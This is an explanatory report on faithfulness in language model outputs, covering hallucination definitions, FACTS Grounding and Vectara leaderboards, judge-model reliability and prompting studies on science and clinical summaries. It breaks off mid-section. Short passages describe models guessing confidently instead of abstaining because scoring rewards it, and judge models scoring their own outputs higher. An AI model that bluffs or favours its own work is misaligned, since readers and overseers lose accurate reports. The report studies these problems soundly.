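# Keeping language model outputs faithful to their sources: prompting, checking, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

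## What it means for an answer to be faithful to its source

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time, using statistical patterns drawn from a large body of writing. People often give a model a document and ask it to work from that document alone, for example to summarise a patient's hospital record or answer a question about a contract. In a common variant, retrieval-augmented generation, a search system first finds passages relevant to the question, and the model then answers from those passages. The output is usually fluent, but it does not always match the source. The model may add a detail, reverse a finding or present a narrow result as a general one, and a reader who has not seen the source cannot easily tell.

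Researchers call the property at stake faithfulness. The source is the document or documents that the model receives with instructions to work from them. An output is faithful when the source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is true. A claim is the smallest statement that someone could check on its own, so "the patient is 64 and takes aspirin" contains two claims, and a hospital record might support one of them and not the other. (Researchers also use "faithfulness" for whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects the process that really produced its answer, which is another matter.)

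### One source, five sentences

Take this invented notice as the source:

> In an eight-week trial, 120 adults with mild asthma used either a new inhaler or a placebo. Those who used the new inhaler woke at night with symptoms less often than the placebo group. Two of them left the trial early because of headaches.

A model that summarises the notice might produce any of the following sentences.

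| Candidate sentence | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| Adults with mild asthma woke less often with symptoms on the new inhaler than on a placebo. | Supported |
| The new inhaler increased lung capacity. | Unsupported |
| Everyone who used the new inhaler completed the trial. | Contradicted |
| Asthma narrows the airways. | True in the world, absent from the source |
| The new inhaler relieves asthma. | Broader than the source |

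Only the sentence about night waking is faithful. The one about lung capacity is an unsupported claim, meaning that the source neither states nor implies it, though it may well be true. The sentence about airways is also unsupported, even though it is medically correct. "Everyone completed the trial" is a contradicted claim, because two people left. The error in "The new inhaler relieves asthma" is probably the easiest to miss, since every word has some counterpart in the notice. The sentence leaves out the limits to adults, mild asthma, night-time symptoms and eight weeks, so it also covers a child with severe asthma, about whom the trial produced no evidence.

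A faithful answer can use different wording from its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a Google study of news summaries, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document as faithful. Deciding what a reader can infer takes some judgement. In their example, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two. A summary that says "President Obama" goes beyond the article by their rule.

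Many papers call unfaithful content "hallucination", a word with two meanings. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summarisers, points out that some researchers use it for text that conflicts with world knowledge and others for text that departs from its input. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides the second kind into "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which add content that the source does not support.

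### Truth, completeness and relevance

An output is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. Some authors treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes factuality and faithfulness synonyms. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes this usage but rejects it, arguing that it is clearer to separate source knowledge from world knowledge. The two properties can differ in practice. In an example from *FaithBench*, a passage states that water has a smell, so the output "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful.

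An answer can also be faithful to its source but false. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence document naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. When asked to answer from the document, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 named Nutter, which was faithful to the document but false because the document was wrong. Methods that improve faithfulness cannot correct a mistaken source, and a very faithful model will repeat its mistakes.

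Researchers disagree about whether a summariser should ever add true background of its own. Maynez and colleagues were in favour if the additions were correct and improved the summary, but over 90% of the unfaithful summaries from their best system were also factually wrong. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, cites a study in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities in summaries were true. The results differ at least partly because Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as factual only if everything in it was true, while the other study judged each entity separately. The question matters less for a contract or a medical record, because the reader wants to know what the document contains, and correcting an error without saying so hides the fact that the document is wrong.

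Completeness is another separate property. A summary of the inhaler notice that leaves out the headaches contains no unsupported claim, but a doctor who relied on it would miss the only harm the trial recorded. Checking only the output's claims cannot reveal that it omits something important from the source.

A faithful answer may also be irrelevant. A model asked about side effects could copy the notice's opening sentence, which would be faithful but useless. Maynez and colleagues saw the same weakness in automatic tests of support. Any document supports its own first sentence, so a system can earn a perfect score by copying it. A benchmark must therefore check usefulness as well as support. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), on legal question answering, addresses this by counting an answer as "ideal" only if it attempts the question and is fully supported,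 correct and complete. When the retrieved text contained the necessary passages along with random irrelevant ones, 64.0% of answers met all four conditions.

When the source does not contain the answer, as when someone asks whether children may use the inhaler described in the notice, the model should abstain by declining to answer or by stating that the source does not contain the answer. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes the behaviour to aim for with questions that depend on two facts. The model should usually abstain if the text contains only one of the facts and answer if it contains both. Adding a distracting passage should not change the answer unless the passage undermines the evidence for it. Abstention can also be an error when the source does support an answer, since a model that declines every question makes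 no unsupported claims about the subject but is useless.

### Why models depart from a source they can read

An answer can depart from its source partly because the model also draws on knowledge from training. Training stores many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and an answer can draw on these as readily as on the document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls a clash between stored knowledge and the document a context-memory conflict, as distinct from a conflict between several documents or an inconsistency within the stored knowledge.

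Estimates of how often models answer from stored knowledge instead of the source vary widely. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often ignored the text they were given. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, and in the other they adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time. He attributes the difference to how the experimenters made their false documents. The first group swapped a name in a passage that otherwise still fitted the original person, while the second wrote fluent new passages without that mismatch.

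His own experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each with a false one-sentence document. Shown the document alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the document, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second set-up, Claude adopted the false answer less often for famous items (71.7%) than for obscure ones (95.3%). The wording of the request mattered most. In a smaller test with 100 of the questions, all five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

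These figures suggest that a plain instruction can settle a conflict when the source is one clear sentence. They are weaker evidence about a forty-page record, and Jeripity Venkata cautions that findings from artificial conflicts do not transfer reliably to real retrieval systems. There is also no obvious part of the model to adjust instead. Researchers have found some attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) that mainly promote stored facts and others that mainly promote the document. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so altering a single head may not reliably steer a model towards stored facts or towards the document.

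A model can also use stored knowledge to fill a gap in the source when the two don't conflict. One system in the study by Maynez and colleagues summarised an article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London. It added the year of the election, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. In the same sentence, it wrongly called him "Zac Goldwin" and described him as a would-be Labour candidate.

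Another cause is that training examples often contain unsupported content themselves. Maynez and colleagues worked with 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the journalist's one-sentence introduction as its summary. These introductions often contained facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Three trained annotators examined 500 of the articles and judged that 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained something the article did not support. For the four automatic systems, the figure ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%, much as one would expect of models that learned by imitating such summaries. Imitation doesn't explain all the errors, however, because between 16.9% and 19.9% of the systems' summaries misrepresented material that was in the article, compared with 7.4% of the journalists'. The systems are primitive by current standards and these rates no longer describe what models do,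 but any later data set can have the same flaw.

Finally, developers often reward answering over abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points and abstaining still scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

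They also tested how this affects a safety measure. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a step that withheld an answer when two independent attempts disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the step cut wrong answers from roughly 28% to 9% of the questions. It also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With one point deducted for each error, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The models had no source document, but the same arithmetic applies when a document doesn't answer the question.

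Human preferences may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people comparing answers often prefer a confident one to a hedged one, so training on their choices favours plausible invention over admitting ignorance. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that every model tested gave wrong answers in many cases where the text was insufficient and it should have abstained. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove it.

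### Four routes and four criteria

Developers have four main ways to reduce these errors, and they act at different points:

- Prompting acts on the input. The developer changes the instructions, the examples or the arrangement of the source, and leaves the model as it is.
- Checking acts on the output. After the model has written its answer, a second step compares the claims with the source, often by means of a checker, a model that takes a source and a claim and reports whether the one supports the other. Software or a person can then correct, remove or flag whatever fails.
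- Supervised fine-tuning acts on the weights. It trains the model further to imitate example outputs, and so depends on how faithful those examples are.
- Reinforcement learning also acts on the weights, but the model produces its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from an automatic test or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer.

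This report compares the methods on four criteria, including cost and the need for labelled data. Cost includes both upfront expenses, such as a training run, and the expense of each output, such as a longer prompt or an extra call to a checker. The expense per output matters more to a hospital that produces a million summaries a year than to a law firm that needs fifty. Labelled data means the examples that people must write, mark or rank before a method works. Producing these examples can be the larger expense when only doctors or lawyers are qualified to do it.

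Measured faithfulness is the share of claims, or of whole outputs, that the source supports, as judged by people or by an automatic test. The two units can give very different scores. If the source supports 98% of a model's claims and errors are independent, about 33% of outputs with twenty claims will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98²⁰). A model can also raise its score by leaving things out, so a gain in measured faithfulness means little without the rates of omission and abstention.

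The last criterion is suitability for uses where one error does serious harm. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. An average over many outputs gives both errors the same weight. For the elevator, it matters how severe the remaining errors are, whether the system abstains when the source doesn't contain the answer, and whether a person can trace each claim back to the source in time to stop a wrong one.

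## Measuring faithfulness: the FACTS Grounding benchmark

Comparing the four routes requires a way to score faithfulness. In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark that scores long answers a model writes from a single document. Despite its name, it tests faithfulness rather than factuality.

### How one answer gets its score

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, which has 1,719 prompts. Half are public and half are private, so that developers cannot train their models on the whole test. Each prompt contains a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the requests based on web documents about subjects such as finance, medicine and law. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), with a maximum of 32,000.

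One document in FACTS Grounding is a study comparing pregnancies in women aged 40 or over with pregnancies in women aged 25 to 35. The model being tested is asked to summarize outcomes across the obstetric, fetal and neonatal complications that the researchers examined. Three judges, which are general language models prompted to grade another model's output, then grade the reply. The first version of the benchmark used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges.

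The judges first decide whether the reply addresses the request. If all three find that it does not, the reply counts as inaccurate, even if it is faithful to the source.

Next, each judge decides whether the prompt and its document support every claim in the reply. The reply fails if any claim is unsupported, but the judges ignore greetings and other sentences that need no evidence. Gemini and GPT-4o label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and copy out the passage that supports or contradicts it. They are instructed to label a sentence unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable.

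Each judge scores a model by the percentage of the model's replies that the judge passes, and the model's final score is the average of the judges' scores. If two judges pass the pregnancy summary and the third finds an unsupported sentence, the summary counts as two-thirds of an accurate answer.

### Evasive answers and partial judges

The benchmark checks whether a reply addresses the request in order to catch answers that are faithful but evasive. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the financial report and would earn full marks without the check. In the first results, applying the check lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash from 85.8% to 82.9%, and it lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dropped from 85.6% to 83.6%.

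The check removes only the worst replies, since all three judges must agree to disqualify one. The judges are also poor at this task. Each matched the human verdict on 67% to 70% of 450 test replies, and a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have matched 67%. A summary that leaves out an important complication could easily pass, so the benchmark is a weak test for omissions. It also does not test abstention, because the annotators wrote requests that the document can answer.

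Using several judges limits the effect of any one judge's bias. Models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. On the public prompts, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave itself the highest score of the nine models tested, while the other two judges both placed it fourth. On the private prompts, however, Claude placed itself fourth too.

The judges differed much more in strictness. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 70.8% of the public replies from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o passed 50.2% of the same replies. Averaging their scores stops one lenient or severe judge from setting the result, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the judges make.

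### Version 2 and the scores of leading models

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of FACTS Grounding in December 2025, with the same prompts, a revised judge prompt and two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It is one of a suite of four tests, and the others cover closed-book questions, web search and questions about images. Kaggle, a data science platform, runs the leaderboard and keeps the private prompts, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The table gives results for ten of the fifteen models, with the closed-book scores for comparison.

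| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 (%) | Closed-book questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.2 points higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Each model's score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Judges favouring Google's models cannot easily explain it either, because both models are Google's. Gemini 3 Pro came first in the suite as a whole because it did far better on closed-book questions and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below the older GPT-5. Developers therefore cannot assume that upgrading to a newer model will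 make summaries more faithful.

In the closed-book test, the model answers short factual questions without a document, so the test measures knowledge stored during training. Models rank very differently in the two columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second of the fifteen at working from a document but answered fewer than a third of the closed-book questions correctly, while o3 did much better from memory than from a document. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, is also closed-book. Its "hallucination rate" reflects how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact, not how often it misreports a source.

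Scores depend heavily on the benchmark version. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of developers' self-reported results, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently on the first version. The released model scored 74.2% on the second version, which uses the same prompts, so the change of judges probably accounts for most of the drop. An apparent gain between an old score and a new one may therefore not be real.

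By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since, but the reversals in the table suggest that their predecessors' scores are a poor guide to how they will score.

### Reasoning models and Vectara's leaderboard

Some reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, did badly on FACTS Grounding. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview came in the last two places among nine models on the first version, with 62.0% and 61.7%, and o3 and o4-mini came in the last two among fifteen on the second. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored nine points higher than o3. But two other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, came first and third.

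Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, runs a second leaderboard with similarly mixed results. It asks each model to summarise a set of articles, and a dedicated checker scores each summary between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of articles whose summary scores below 0.5. Vectara found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a higher hallucination rate than DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model. The company has since switched to a larger, harder set of documents intended to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

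Vectara also has a leaderboard that replaces the checker with a judge called FaithJudge. When FaithJudge grades an answer about an article, its prompt includes other models' answers about the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that this brings the judge's verdicts notably closer to human ones than those of earlier automatic methods. The three lowest hallucination rates on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) belong to models that can reason before answering: 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.78% for a later release of R1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had a rate of 12.52%, between GPT-4.1 at 11.94% and GPT-4o at 15.85%.

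Some reasoning models depart from their sources unusually often, but the results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models less faithful. A developer therefore has to test the particular model on the particular task. Failure rates from different leaderboards are not directly comparable, because the tasks and judges differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 6.65% of answers under FaithJudge and 25.8% under FACTS Grounding, although both count whole answers.

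### Rates per claim and per answer

Many studies report the share of claims that the source does not support, whereas FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboards report on whole answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. The error rate per claim is 2%. The rate per answer depends on how the 40 errors are spread:

| Spread of the 40 unsupported claims | Answers with at least one |
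|---|---|
| Never two in the same answer | 40 of 100 |
| Independent of one another | about 33 of 100 |
| Five in each affected answer | 8 of 100 |
| All in two answers | 2 of 100 |

The earlier estimate of 33% assumed independent errors, but real errors probably cluster to some extent, because one misread sentence in the source may lead to several unsupported claims. Converting an error rate per claim into a rate per answer therefore requires knowing how errors are distributed across answers.

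Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If errors are independent and occur at the same 2% rate per claim, about 10% of five-claim answers would contain one, compared with 64% of fifty-claim answers. A model that writes longer, more informative answers can therefore score worse on FACTS Grounding than a terse model with the same error rate per claim. The check for evasive replies corrects for this only in extreme cases.

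The same calculation in reverse converts Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% into an unsupported-claim rate of about 1.5%, assuming 20 claims per answer and independent errors. The same model can therefore seem unreliable or reliable depending on which rate is reported. The rate per answer is usually more relevant to a reader who will act on a whole discharge summary or contract review, while the rate per claim is more useful to an editor estimating how many corrections each page will need.

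### How often judges agree with people

All these scores depend on the judges being right. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges for the second version with human ratings of 320 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 75.9% of the answers and GPT-5 on 71.6%. People had rated about 79% of the answers as faithful, so a judge that rated every answer as faithful would have agreed with them more often than either model did.

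Such a judge would be useless, so the team chose judges by macro-F1 rather than raw agreement. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge recognises faithful answers and how well it recognises unfaithful ones, which gives the rarer unfaithful answers equal weight. The new judges scored about 65 out of 100 on this measure, and the old ones scored between 53 and 60 on the same answers.

The published rates make it possible to work out what kinds of mistakes the new judges made:

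| Judge | Unfaithful answers passed | Faithful answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

If the judges made mistakes at these rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all faithful would score only about 78%, so the leading scores of 74% and 76% would be close to the maximum. But the rates cannot hold for every model, because they imply that a model with no faithful answers would score about 42%, and o3 and o4-mini scored less than that. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence of a large gap between two models than of either model's true percentage of faithful answers. Errors of this size also matter when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training.

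Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SummEval (1,600 summaries) and QAGS-C (235 summaries), two older collections of news summaries that experts had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read the articles and summaries, quoted any hallucinated words they found and gave a reason. Their verdicts matched the expert labels 86% to 89% of the time. This is well above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 75.9% on FACTS Grounding, perhaps because the task was easier, with articles averaging under 400 words and summaries about 50 to 60.

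Two people then reviewed cases in which at least one model's verdict differed from the label, covering all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. When both models' verdicts differed from the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. They agreed with Gemini in 26 of the 35 cases where only its verdict differed, and with GPT-5 Mini in 4 of the 22 where only its verdict did. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

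These results show that expert labels contain errors, but they probably overstate how many. The two reviewers were study authors, and they saw the models' verdicts and reasons before deciding. Fluent explanations may have swayed them, as Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge. When the reviewers could not resolve a disagreement, a majority vote decided the case, and the two models had two of the five votes. The study also did not review cases in which both models agreed with the original label, so any mistake that all three shared still counts as a correct answer. The reviewers, working from the same evidence, at first disagreed with each other on 12% of the QAGS-C cases and 17% of the SummEval cases, and no judge can agree with both reviewers where they differ. These were the disputed summaries, however, and so harder than average.

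## Prompting: science summaries and clinical notes

A prompt is the instructions, source and request that a model receives before it starts to write. Developers usually try changing the instructions first, because it takes minutes and needs no training. The table shows five common techniques, with invented example wordings for the asthma inhaler notice.

| Technique | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Restrict the model to the source | "Use only the notice below. Add nothing that it does not state." |
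| Allow abstention | "If the notice does not contain the answer, reply NOT STATED." |
| Extract quotations first | "Copy out the sentences that bear on the question, then answer from those alone." |
| Present the source as someone's view | "The trial team reported the following. According to the team, did the inhaler help?" |
| Ask for a second pass | "Compare this draft with the notice and delete whatever the notice does not support." |

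Restricting the model to the source is meant to stop it from drawing on knowledge from its training. This was enough for Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence documents, but longer sources are harder. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the registry records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts forbade any information from outside the record. One annotator scored 51 of the outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on whether they went beyond the trial data. The average was 1.55, so at least 45% received the lowest score. The restriction may still have helped, since Williams did not try a prompt without it.

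Models need explicit permission to abstain because a request for a summary implies that there is something to summarise. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* instructed models to reply INSUFFICIENT_FINDINGS if an abstract contained no substantive results. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, apparently a later version of the same work, adds that the metrics scored this reply like any other summary. A model could therefore lose marks for abstaining correctly, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues criticised.

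Models may also be too quick to choose an option such as "uncertain" when the prompt offers one. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) asked three models how strongly sets of research papers supported 96 conclusions drawn from them. People had labelled every conclusion "moderate" or "weak". When the models could also choose "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", their average macro-F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.22. Much of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted any use of the extra options as an error because the human labels never included them. When Fu and colleagues counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score was 0.65, up from 0.56 with two options. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash did not improve.

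Quoting first puts the relevant passage directly before the answer. A simple text search can confirm that the quotation is genuine, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim that follows it. Developers can also train a system to quote, as with GopherCite. In a related technique, the developer repeats sentences from the source in the prompt. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) tested this with six models on eight abstracts about yeast. The summaries shared more words with the abstracts, even when the repeated sentences were random ones. But shared words are poor evidence of support. For example, "Everyone who used the new inhaler completed the trial" takes most of its words from the inhaler notice and contradicts it.

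*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) introduced the technique of presenting the source document as a narrator's statement and asking for the narrator's opinion. That question can be answered only from the document, whereas a question about the world encourages the model to use what it remembers.

A second pass may help because comparing one sentence with a source is a narrower task than writing a summary. But a model that misread the source the first time may misread it again.

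Developers can also add example summaries to the prompt. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* did this after GPT-4o attributed earlier events to the current visit.

### A request for accuracy that made summaries broader

A general instruction to be accurate can make summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of full medical articles. For the abstracts, they gave each model up to three prompts. One only requested a summary, another included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the third told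 the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Human coders looked for three kinds of broad statement about a study's results:

- Generics are statements about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "inhalers relieve asthma".
- Present-tense claims turn what happened in one trial into a standing fact. "Patients woke less often" becomes "patients wake less often".
- Recommendations turn a finding into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe the new inhaler".

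A text with at least one such statement counted as generalised, and any other text as restricted. Two experts coded the texts. As a check, a third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The main measure is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. With the simple prompt, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries were generalised, so its rate was 26%, and the accuracy prompt raised the count to 87 and the rate to 67%. The table shows the rates for the six models that received all three prompts.

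| Model | Simple prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Accuracy prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Only the 80 restricted abstracts could be broadened, so these percentages understate how often a model broadened a text when it could. With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek broadened 67 of the 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8 and also narrowed 4 of the 20 generalised abstracts, which brought its net rate down to 4%.

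Overall, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalised summary by 1.9 compared with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half of a model's summaries were generalised to begin with, that would raise the share to 66%, which is a smaller increase than Peters and Chin-Yee's description of such summaries as about twice as likely. The result is also less secure than that description suggests, because its p-value of 0.020 only just met the researchers' threshold of 0.025 and the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek's rate rose by 41 points, while the rates of the other four models that got worse rose by between 4 and 15.

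### Does a broader summary misrepresent the source?

Some of the changes the coders caught are serious. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which drops the time limit and adds a claim about safety. Other changes are slight. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and the coders counted a ChatGPT summary as broader largely because it put the finding in the present tense.

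In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study detects departures from an abstract's wording without showing which are unjustified. He argues that abstracts in elite journals are unusually cautious and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. This is a fair criticism of the absolute rates. Some of these summaries would count as faithful under the definition used by Maynez and colleagues, which allows whatever a reader can infer from the source.

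The strictness of the coding rules is a weaker objection to the effect of the prompt. The coders applied the same rules to every prompt, so strictness alone cannot explain why DeepSeek's rate more than doubled. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts write for other experts. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the odds of containing such conclusions compared with the expert summaries.

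### Possible explanations

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. They did not test this idea, and Claude improved with the same instruction, which counts against it as a general rule.

They also suggest that training on human preferences rewards confident, widely applicable answers. That might explain why many models broaden findings in the first place, but not the effect of the prompt, because each model had the same training whichever prompt it received. Training would explain that effect only if a request for accuracy led the model to write in the style that raters rewarded.

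Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had 432 people rate 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.69 points more. If models associate generics with credibility, asking them for accuracy might well produce more generics.

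The rest of the data fit this account poorly. The models also rated the past-tense and hedged versions as more credible than laypeople did, so they showed no special preference for generics. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best communicate a typical finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic 52% of the time, against 6% for people, but DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time. Yet the accuracy prompt had raised DeepSeek's rate of broadening more than any other model's, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Rating a sentence is also a different task from writing a summary.

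Length is a simpler possible explanation. One broad statement was enough for a whole summary to count as generalised, so longer summaries had more chances to qualify. Peters and Chin-Yee say they asked for "systematic, detailed, and faithful" summaries in their prompts, and detail adds length. Their regression did not include length, so they cannot rule this explanation out.

### Newer models

The most recent models in the study date from early 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the full experiment on later ones. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the study itself as the source, and did not reliably see the same broadening. He calls this anecdotal because it involved a single article. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 to summarise a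 medical consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries. It found no significant differences, but the models generated each summary only once, and a small test can easily miss a real difference.

Newer models may therefore not have the problem, or may have it in a milder form. The original study still shows that the same instruction can improve one model's summaries and make another's worse, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on its replacement.

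Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a more specific instruction, to report results in the past tense. They did not test it, but a reader can check whether a model has followed it much more easily than with "be accurate".

### Revising a prompt against doctors' labels

Specific instructions worked well in a study of clinical notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to turn transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors into notes for the patient's record. They tried 18 configurations of prompt and workflow on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells a tool for this task, so they had a commercial interest in showing that the notes could be safe. The first prompts they tested came from the company's product.

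Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked every sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, and every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were unsupported. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%). The percentages have different denominators; by count, there were about nine omissions for every unsupported sentence.

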